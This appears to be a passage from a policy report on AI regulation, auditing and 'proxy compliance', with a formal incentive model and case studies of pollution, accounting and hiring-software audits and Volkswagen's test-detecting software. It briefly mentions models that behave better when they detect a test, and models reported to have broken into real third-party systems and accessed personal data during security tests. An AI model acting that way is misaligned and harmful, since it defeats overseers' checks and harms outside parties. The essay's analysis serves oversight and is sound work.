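Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) is the best-known defence of requiring firms to plan and manage their own risks, the practice these criticisms attack. Regulators can instead specify the technology a firm must use or the result it must achieve. Specifying technology works when firms are alike, and specifying results works when the regulator can measure them. Where firms differ and nobody can measure results well, requiring firms to plan is the sensible choice, because they know their own operations best. Food safety rules, for example, require a producer to identify the points where contamination could enter, set limits there and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer also argued that officials must check firms' plans where private and public interests diverge.

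The case for management-based regulation is close to the argument for SB 53 from the evidence dilemma. Such regulation is most attractive where nobody can measure results, but that is also where Meyer and Rowan expect documents to be decoupled from practice. Both could be right, in which case management-based regulation would be the least bad tool available to officials and would still often fail. The argument also assumes that firms differ from one another, which is less true of frontier AI than of food. A handful of companies build broadly similar models, so a regulator could specify the technology for matters such as protecting weights.

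Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found evidence that internal compliance staff can matter. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they interviewed leading corporate privacy officers in the United States and Europe. They found that officers in American firms had real influence over strategy and product design, even though American privacy statutes were patchy and vague. They credited an active and unpredictable Federal Trade Commission, laws that forced companies to disclose data breaches, and a growing profession that shared good practice. Their findings contradict Krawiec's view that vague law lets firms suit themselves, because these officers used the uncertainty to argue for doing more.

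The sample explains part of the conflict, since Bamberger and Mulligan sought out officers regarded as leaders, who are likely to describe their own work as influential. Google's perfect assessment also came from that regulatory system. But the breach laws may be a better explanation. They forced firms to disclose failures, so a privacy officer could point to another company's disaster. A safety officer has less to point to under SB 53, because its definition of an incident leaves out most near misses.

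*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), an article on corporate social responsibility by Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, argues that a company is not necessarily hypocritical when its statements promise more than it does. Employees and critics can hold managers to an aspiration they have announced, and the embarrassment of falling short can change what the company does. On this view, punishing every gap between talk and action would teach firms to promise only what they already do. This is a serious objection to strict liability for frameworks. But announcing aspirations works this way only if somebody can see the gap and the firm cannot easily withdraw its statements. SB 53 only partly meets the second condition, because a firm must follow its framework but may rewrite it.

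### Where the theories disagree

These theories imply different outcomes after a firm publishes a policy. They are easy to blend into a general suspicion of compliance documents, which no evidence could count against.

| Account | What people in and around the firm then do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and Rowan | Staff carry on much as before, and managers avoid measuring results | Managers invite outsiders to measure results when nobody requires it |
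| Power | Staff move towards work that leaves good records | Staff keep up important work that no auditor will see |
| Edelman | Judges and officials come to accept the policy as compliance | Judges routinely ask how the policy works in practice |
| Krawiec | The firm expands its programme as far as the legal reward justifies | Violations fall after similar firms adopt such programmes |
| Bromley and Powell | Staff follow the policy, and the harm continues | Harm falls when staff follow the policy and rises when they stop |
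| Coglianese and Lazer | Managers look for risks and find ways to reduce them | Plans stay the same while the risks change |
| Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen | Critics quote the policy, and practice moves towards it | The firm drops the promise once critics quote it |

Several of these theories could hold inside one company. An infrastructure team might carry out the security policy effectively while the team responsible for internal agents ignores its own policy. The sharpest conflict is between Meyer and Rowan, who expect managers to shield the work from outside checks, and Power, who fears that the checks will reshape the work. More auditing would help if Meyer and Rowan are right about a given safeguard, but it could do harm if Power is right.

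Edelman's and Krawiec's theories also differ in what they predict would happen if policies stopped earning firms legal credit. The policies should shrink if firms write them mainly to reduce liability, as Krawiec argues, but survive if firms write them because a respectable firm is expected to have one, as Edelman argues. Neither theory explains why a particular safeguard fails, which requires examining the safeguard itself.

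### Telling an empty policy from one that does not work

If harm continues at a firm with a compliance policy, the firm may have ignored the policy or followed it faithfully to no effect. The studies that Krawiec reviews compare firms' compliance structures with their violations, so a null result does not show which of these happened.

An investigator can check whether staff carry out a policy by examining the records of the running system. If many requests on the routes the policy covers bypassed the classifier, the firm has failed, at least in part, to carry out the policy. To check whether the practice works, the investigator has to change it and compare the results, for example by sending the same harmful requests to the model with the classifier on and then off. If the records show that the classifier ran on all covered routes, but the model gives about as many harmful answers with it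 on as with it off, the firm carried out a policy that does not work.

The records may be tedious to obtain, and a firm could falsify them, but they concern events that either happened or didn't. The comparison depends on which requests testers send, and nobody has a complete list of the ways people might misuse a model or the ways it might misbehave unprompted. Even with a representative sample, ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If testers send n requests and see no failure, the highest failure rate p compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Ten thousand tests without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, so a service that handled 100 million similar requests could fail 30,000 times. The calculation doesn't account for attackers who adapt, or for a model that behaves better when it detects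 a test.

Means-ends decoupling is also hard to correct through enforcement. A regulator can order a firm that ignores its own framework to keep its promise, but a firm that follows an ineffective framework may have broken no promise. Ordering it to comply more strictly would then change nothing, or would take up the time of engineers who might have found a better safeguard. The firm needs research into the model's behaviour, and the American laws do not oblige anyone to succeed at that.

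## A formal model of firms' incentives

Krawiec claims that firms buy compliance programmes for the legal credit, a calculation that economists can model. Burnat and Davidson (2026) do so in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* for an AI vendor that sells to a business customer and faces a regulator who can fine it only on evidence. They conclude that a vendor acting in its own interest will often practise proxy compliance, even though nobody in the model lies or makes a mistake.

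### The players and their choices

The vendor moves first and chooses two quantities, auditability (t) and mitigation (e). Auditability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily others can gather evidence about the system, for instance through logs or testing rights. Mitigation lowers the probability of harm from θ to θ − e, with a minimum of zero. The customer buys only if t reaches a level that a certification scheme or procurement rules require.

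The customer sees both choices, buys the system and sets a level of monitoring, m. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the customer can use evidence of harm to get something, such as compensation. With evidence, it can recover a fraction δ of its loss, κ. But a customer that has built its software and working habits around one vendor can't credibly threaten to leave, so a switching cost, s, reduces the fraction to δ/(1 + s).

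Harm may then occur. The chance that evidence emerges is p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm), where α and β measure how much auditability t and monitoring m raise that chance. Independent auditors add exposure Δ, which depends on neither the vendor's cooperation nor the customer's effort. If the penalty is λF, the vendor expects to pay λF(θ − e)(p + Δ).

Each additional unit of effort costs the firm more than the last. Mitigation effort e costs k_e e²/2, where k_e scales the cost, and k_t and k_m play the same role for auditability and monitoring.

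### Why the vendor stops at the required auditability

Once the customer has agreed to buy, more auditability (a higher t) costs the vendor money and makes a fine more likely, without bringing more sales. The customer monitors an easily audited system less, which partly offsets the added risk of a fine. But Burnat and Davidson show that the overall chance of evidence always rises with t, at the rate α exp(−αt − βm)/(1 + βm). The vendor therefore chooses exactly the required t.

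This result depends on the customer buying based on t alone, which is odd when the customer can also see e. A hospital that could see weak safeguards would presumably pay less or go elsewhere. A more realistic assumption is that buyers check certificates because they can't see the safeguards. But the next step requires buyers' monitoring to respond to e, which would be impossible if they couldn't see it. Fortunately, that response adds little to the numbers.

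### How much the vendor mitigates

The vendor adds mitigation until the next unit costs as much as it saves in expected fines. The next unit costs k_e e. It saves λF(p + Δ) directly, because there is less harm to pay for. It also leaves the customer with less harm to find, so the customer monitors less and evidence of the remaining harm becomes rarer, which saves the vendor a further λF(1 − p)βm/(1 + βm). Setting the cost equal to the two savings gives the central result:

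e* = (λF/k_e)[H + Δ], where H = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)/(1 + βm)

The vendor's best choice of e is e*, which cannot exceed θ because at e = θ no harm is left to prevent. H is roughly the chance of evidence without auditors, plus a small amount for the customer's relaxed monitoring. The customer's m solves a second equation, k_m m = κ(θ − e)[δ/(1 + s)]β exp(−αt − βm), which sets the cost of slightly more monitoring equal to what the customer expects to recover through it. Only one pair of e and m satisfies both equations.

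If society loses 1 from each harm, the best level of mitigation is 1/k_e or θ, whichever is smaller. Burnat and Davidson define proxy compliance as any case where t is at the required level but e* is below the best level. This definition is very broad, since it includes a vendor that does 99% of the best level of mitigation. In their chart, they use the label "proxy-dominant" only for cases where e* is below half of the best level.

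In this model, a higher required t raises e*. Compliance documents that make evidence easier to get are therefore not the empty formality that Meyer and Rowan described. A longer framework that gives nobody new evidence does not change t.

### The worked example

Burnat and Davidson set θ at 0.6, the required t at 0.2 and the remaining cost and sensitivity parameters at 1. The penalty, λF, is also 1, so a vendor caught every time would pay for the whole harm. The best level of mitigation for society is 0.6, which prevents all harm.

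| Setting | s | Δ | Monitoring m | Mitigation e* | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High switching costs, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Lower switching costs, no audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Lower switching costs, strong audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Lower switching costs reduce expected harm by about 27%, because the customer can recover half its loss instead of a tenth, which makes monitoring worthwhile. In the last row, the customer stops monitoring because there is nothing left to find. That row changes two things at once, but the audit accounts for the whole effect. Burnat and Davidson's formula implies that audit exposure of about 0.42 is enough for full mitigation in this example, however high the switching costs are.

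### Internal testing, where no customer watches

Burnat and Davidson do not model a firm that tests or uses a model in-house. We can extend their example to that case by setting m to 0, since there is no customer. With t still at 0.2 and no audit, H is 1 − exp(−0.2), so e* is about 0.18 and expected harm is about 0.42. Their equations approach the same values as switching costs grow without limit, because a customer with no recourse doesn't monitor either. Restoring full mitigation requires audit exposure of about 0.42 (0.60 − 0.18).

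Keeping t at 0.2 is generous to the firm. A procurement requirement does not apply when there is no buyer, and without a law to replace it, the firm would choose t = 0. Then e* would be 0, harm would stay at 0.6, and auditors would have to supply all 0.6 of the exposure. California's confidential summaries of internal-use risk raise t above zero, though probably not by much.

The extension is unfair to firms in one respect, because some of the harm from internal use falls on them. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that misaligned models could undermine its own research and introduce vulnerabilities into its systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If a fifth of the harm fell on the firm itself, e* would rise by 0.2 to about 0.38, and expected harm would fall to about 0.22. The firm would still disregard the harm to others,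 which can be considerable. Anthropic disclosed in the same prospectus that four of its models had broken into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One of them changed system settings and accessed somebody's personal information.

### What the fines amount to

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53, in about 13 minutes. Anthropic, with revenue of $16.96 billion, takes in the same amount in about 8 minutes, although it includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, or a little over two hours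 of OpenAI's revenue. The stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The EU's maximum fine for a firm of this size is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, so it grows with the firm. RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion, which makes the maximum fine in 2026 about $392 million, or 3.6 days of third-quarter sales. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page allows the same fine for misleading information and for refusing officials access to an AI model. In the formal model, such a fine directly punishes low auditability, so the vendor can no longer save money by keeping t low.

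Minutes of revenue are a poor guide to deterrence, because a vendor has to weigh the fine against the cost of the safeguard. The worked example can be used to compare the two. Suppose the harm is $1 billion, the property-damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. With the example's parameters, full mitigation would cost $180 million and prevent $600 million of expected damage. The table below is again an extension of Burnat and Davidson's model. It applies different penalties to internal testing with t at 0.2.

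| Penalty | Chance of harm if evidence emerges 18% of the time | Chance of harm if evidence always emerges |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum) | 59.98% | 59.9% |
| $392 million (EU ceiling for OpenAI in 2026) | 52.9% | 20.8% |
| $1 billion (equal to the harm) | 41.9% | 0% |

The model only loosely matches the laws. California does not penalise the harm itself, and penalties for several violations could add up. The EU can fine a firm that has harmed nobody, and it may well impose less than the maximum.

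Even so, the first row shows a weakness in the paper's strongest theorem. Burnat and Davidson prove that enough audit exposure ends proxy compliance at any level of switching costs and with any positive penalty, but their proof relies on Δ being an index with no upper limit. If p + Δ is an actual probability, it cannot exceed 1, and no amount of auditing can make up for a very small fine. In the first row, the vendor would pay only a thousandth of the damage even if auditors caught every harm.

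### Incentives that pull the other way

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a simpler game, based on Indian data law, that counts reputational damage as well as fines. The company complies if compliance costs less than the sum of the fine and the reputational loss, multiplied by the chance of a breach that leads to a sanction. One illustration assumes that compliance costs 100 million rupees, the fine is 2.5 billion, the reputational loss is 1 billion and the chance of sanction is 15%. Not complying then costs 525 million on average, so the company complies. It would comply even at a 3% chance, which makes the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matter more than the size of the fine.

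The conclusion changes under California's maximum fine of $1 million. If a safeguard cost OpenAI one hour of sales, or about $4.5 million, a single fine would not outweigh that cost even if detection were certain. At a 15% chance of sanction, the safeguard would pay for itself only if the company expected a sanction to also cause a reputational loss of at least $29 million.

Investors could easily impose a loss of that size. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November. A 1% fall would erase $12.5 billion, or 12,500 times California's maximum fine. But investors also reward speed. Mills reports that Anthropic told them its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,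 Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On that reading, Anthropic will host outside evaluators but will not slow frontier development on its own.

The formal model does not easily explain the evaluators, because it assumes that no vendor offers more auditability than it must. A reputational reward would explain them, but the model does not include one. Restraint can also hurt a firm's reputation, however. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

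Of these incentives, Burnat and Davidson put only the fine and liability for damage into their equations. If a vendor has to pay some share of any harm regardless of the evidence that auditors or customers collect, that payment adds to e* directly. In the internal-testing case, liability for 42% of the harm would have the same effect as audit exposure of 0.42. They present this as a benchmark rather than a description of current law. Europe's revised Product Liability Directive covers software without requiring proof of fault, but a claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, so liability still depends on evidence. In October 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have eased the burden of proof. Damages also stop deterring a firm once they exceed its assets and insurance, and Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the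 capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Employees may matter most for internal use, because they are present when customers are not. In the model, a safety engineer who can go to the authorities acts like a small amount of Δ, because the firm cannot remove that exposure by giving outsiders less access. SB 53 strengthens the engineer's position beyond banning retaliation. According to AGORA's copy of the act, large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the firm must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. How much exposure this adds depends on whether engineers report.

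### Assumptions behind the numbers

Burnat and Davidson chose their parameter values for illustration and did not estimate them from data. The directions of the effects are the same for any positive values, as long as mitigation is less than full, but the sizes depend on the values chosen. For example, doubling the cost of mitigation halves e* to 0.09 in the internal case. Burnat and Davidson propose ways to test the directions, such as checking whether the gap between a vendor's reported performance and independent measurements narrows after outsiders gain access.

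The model treats auditability as a single number, t, which doesn't show which systems auditors can see. The invented firm with the public filter could give testers every log of its public traffic and none from its internal agents, and t would average the two. The model also fixes Δ in advance, as if auditors looked equally hard whatever they expected to find. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits that check whether firms have removed data from trained models, and its auditor chooses how hard to look and bears the cost. Such an auditor might look less hard as safeguards improved, much as Burnat and Davidson's customer does, and the last row of their example would then be too optimistic.

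The assumption that matters most for frontier AI is that mitigation works. Each unit of e removes a unit of harm, so the means-ends decoupling that Bromley and Powell described cannot occur. Suppose instead that each unit removes only half a unit. In the internal case without audit, the firm gains less from its effort, so e* falls from 0.18 to 0.09 and the harm it prevents falls to about 0.045, a quarter of the earlier figure. If evidence always emerged and the fine equalled the harm, the firm would raise e to 0.5, the best level for society at that effectiveness. It would no longer be practising proxy compliance, but expected harm would still be 0.35.

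## What studies of other audit regimes found

In Burnat and Davidson's model, enough auditing can end proxy compliance if the fine is large. Burnat and Davidson assume that auditors report what they find, but real auditors have a reason not to if the company they audit chose them, pays them and can replace them. Illinois will not require audits of frontier developers until 2028, so the evidence about how auditors behave has to come from Indian factories, American company accounts, hiring software and one notorious case involving cars.

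### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly environmental audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Auditors visit a plant three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Under strict formal rules, an audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in their sample, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors are very unlikely to have taken all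 the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 240 stayed under the usual system and 233 came under a four-part reform.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
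3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same points, usually within a couple of weeks, and arrived unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

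The researchers scored accuracy by taking the auditor's reading for each pollutant, subtracting the repeat reading, and dividing by the standard deviation of the repeat readings (a measure of how widely they vary). They then averaged the results. An auditor whose readings matched the repeat readings scored zero, and one who reported too little pollution scored below zero.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made repeat checks at a sample of plants under the usual system, where auditors did not expect them. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre for suspended particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke. The repeat checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit.

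| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

The auditors probably made up figures that showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. Readings could also cluster if plants cleaned up only as far as the law requires, but then the repeat readings would have clustered too, and they did not.

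Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%, though some false reporting remained, as the table shows. It worked by changing how auditors reported, not by attracting more honest ones. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that such firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the reform than at plants under the usual system.

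About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system than at plants under the usual one. One standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, was 203 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the overall difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

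The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report, and in the formal model, too, better evidence changes a firm's behaviour only in proportion to the penalty that follows.

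The trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and accuracy bonuses, because every plant in the reformed group received all four. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, give hints about the bonuses and the repeat checks. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful. Under the usual system, auditors became more accurate after one of their clients had received a repeat check. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money without doing a better audit, and one who is checked but still depends on clients for work gains from a reputation for leniency. Their reasoning is persuasive, but a government that adopted only one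 part could not cite the trial as evidence that it would work.

Around 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, and the reform did not clearly change this. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the effect could fade over time if, for example, the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

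### Company accounts in the United States

Pollution auditors measure a result, while financial auditors also check a company's controls. These are procedures meant to keep its accounts accurate, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, requires the managers of listed companies to report every year on whether these controls work. An outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls, except at smaller companies. California's 2026 laws define an AI audit in a similar way.

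Weaknesses that companies do not disclose are hard to study. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, examined companies that later corrected their published accounts because of errors that could be traced to weak controls. Every company therefore had a serious weakness at the time of the original accounts, but they found that only 32.4% had reported one. The others had reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that disclosed a weakness also fell over time.

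Disclosure varied with incentives. Companies that needed to raise money, and those that paid their auditors more for other services, were less likely to report their weaknesses. Companies that had recently changed their auditor or management were more likely to report them. These correlations don't show that any particular auditor kept quiet to protect a fee, and some managers and auditors may have missed the problem.

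The 32.4% figure also covers only companies that had to correct their accounts. A company that disclosed a weakness early and fixed it before it caused an error would not be in the sample, so the disclosure rate among all companies with weak controls could be higher. It could also be lower, because some weaknesses are never discovered.

In a later study, Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu asked whether anyone punished companies for failing to disclose weaknesses. Of 659 companies that corrected their accounts between late 2004 and 2010, 134 had reported a weakness beforehand and another 314 admitted one only when they made the correction, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. So 30% of the 448 companies that admitted a weakness did so in time to warn investors.

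Companies that had disclosed a weakness before a misstatement generally fared worse afterwards than those that had not. The Securities and Exchange Commission was about 6% more likely to act against them, investors were 5 to 10% more likely to sue, and their chief executive or finance chief was 15 to 26% more likely to leave. The researchers attribute this to managers being unable to deny knowing about a weakness they had put in writing. Companies that disclosed may also have had worse problems to begin with. The researchers adjusted for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

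### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require independent audits of commercial AI systems. It covers software that scores or sorts job applicants. Employers that use it must hire an independent auditor every year, post the audit results on their websites and notify applicants. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

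The audit mostly consists of calculating an "impact ratio" for each group by sex and race. The ratio is the share of the group's applicants that the software selected, divided by the share for the most-selected group. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

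In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audit reports and notices as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, and only 11 employers had posted both. The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for other employers, such as warehouses. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

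The missing notices do not prove that about 95% of employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision, which means the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software, and the law might cover only one of them, depending on how much weight their recruiters give the score, which outsiders cannot see. An employer with no notice on its website may not use such software, may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its use falls outside the law, or may have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

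Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot calculate a violation rate because outsiders do not know how many employers the law covers.

The published audits may also be the more favorable ones. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This can be rational, because a bad ratio, once posted, can be used as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost far more than the city's fine.

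In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger collection, all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. The results were less favorable, with 53% of the audits containing at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, since one audit contains many ratios. Gerchick and colleagues were more worried about the quality of the data, because 83% of the audits were missing the sex or race of some applicants.

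Suppose that in the example above, another 20 applicants had not stated their sex, and all 20 were women. If the software rejected them all, it selected 40 of 120 women, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.67. If it advanced them all, it selected 60 of 120, and the ratio rises to 1. Where audits gave the number of applicants with missing data, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible ratios for every group, and 70% of the ranges extended below 0.8. That figure is a worst case, and if applicants with missing data resembled the rest, the share would be 28%.

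Some audits measured almost nothing. The law allows invented test data where real data are scarce, and one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. Others pooled data from several employers, so readers could not tell whether the results included any applicants to the company that posted them. One auditor gave passes on various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it gave a fail. These practices come close to audit-washing, though most were legal.

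The city did little to find out more. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined its enforcement in December 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the city's own agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). He called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Null compliance would likely cause this trouble for an agency that waits for complaints, because applicants cannot complain about software they do not know about.

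Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers that stopped using AI hiring tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. It is unknown whether this reduced discrimination, since human recruiters can be biased too and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

### What auditors and compliance staff report

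*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved with Local Law 144. The interviewees' biggest practical difficulty was getting data. The law binds the employer, but the software company usually holds the records. Some auditors had to press hard for them or were hindered by confidentiality agreements. City guidance barely covered how to choose a sample. One auditor said it would be very easy to pick rows that gave "stellar results", but that they would never do it. Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split.

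The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some advised clients on how to fix the problems they found. Others thought that such advice compromised independence, and two pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some employers had one of their own departments do the audit and called it independent. One auditor did describe a benefit, saying that the process had pushed clients to document their AI systems and talk about responsible use. A study of published reports would miss this effect.

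Auditors of other kinds of AI report similar problems. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 practitioners from technology companies, government, universities, newsrooms and campaign groups, and catalogued 390 audit tools. They found many tools for testing a system against a known standard, but far fewer for discovering harms that nobody had thought to test for or for getting changes made after an audit. Practitioners often built their own tools and struggled to obtain data that the audited company had not already shaped. The paper also cites a survey of 152 audit practitioners by Sasha Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit.

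Both interview studies recruited participants partly through personal contacts, and some of the New York auditors declined to take part. The samples help identify what can go wrong but are a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman looked inside technology companies for the influence that Bamberger and Mulligan had found among leading privacy officers. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers and others who design products, as well as lawyers and privacy staff. Many engineers thought of privacy narrowly, as giving users notice or keeping data secure, and often made design decisions without the privacy office. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he applied Edelman's theory to privacy and argued that paperwork such as assessments and policies was beginning to substitute for protection. The two accounts of privacy officers could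 both be true, since an officer may have influence with the chief executive but little contact with the people writing the code. Interviews with the staff who write a frontier AI firm's framework would therefore be weak evidence about what its engineers have built.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

An honest auditor with good equipment can still get the wrong answer if the product behaves differently when tested. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on ordinary roads. Regulators had certified both Volkswagen models based on laboratory tests, but on most of the road routes the two cars emitted nitrogen oxides at 5 to 35 times the US limit.

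In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its engine software recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran the emission controls fully only during them. In such a test, the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software used signals such as these to recognise the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

Repeat checks like those in Gujarat would have missed this if they had used the same laboratory procedure, because the car would have passed every time. The researchers caught it by testing the car in ordinary use.

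### What carries over to frontier AI

The evidence on how auditors are chosen and paid transfers best to AI, because it concerns how auditors earn their living rather than what they audit. From 2028, each large developer in Illinois will hire its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did under the usual system. An AI auditor may worry more about its reputation than a small environmental consultancy does, and it would need more than a year to learn a developer's systems, which makes frequent random reassignment wasteful. But losing a client would hurt an AI auditor more, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Illinois could have a state body assign and pay the auditors without waiting for a trial, which would be impossible with so few firms to randomise.

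The Gujarat results also suggest that honest audits will have little effect if penalties are small, because the plants that cut their pollution were the ones at real risk of closure. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not pose a similar risk to a company that earns that much in minutes.

In the Sarbanes-Oxley studies, disclosing a weakness early made it harder for managers to claim ignorance. An internal memo recording doubts about a safeguard would similarly weaken a firm's good-faith defence under SB 53, so firms may prefer not to write such memos. Better auditors would not solve this problem. The 32.4% figure does not apply to frontier AI, because corrections to published accounts eventually expose some hidden weaknesses in accounting, and frontier AI has no equivalent that works as regularly.

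Null compliance is less of a problem in deciding which AI firms a law covers, because the American laws use thresholds of computing power and revenue. These give a firm much less room to declare itself exempt than New York's employers had. The problem does arise with incident reports. If a developer files none, an outsider cannot tell whether nothing happened, whether something happened that fell outside the narrow definition of an incident, or whether the firm withheld a report.

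The comparison is weakest on measurement. In Gujarat, the auditor and the college both measured milligrams of dust per cubic metre of gas, by the same procedure and against a legal limit, so a large and consistent gap between their readings would have shown that the auditor had lied. There is no agreed way to measure model behaviour. Two honest testers who write different prompts will get different failure rates, and some models detect that they are being tested, so a large gap between an auditor's figure and a second team's would not be proof of lying.

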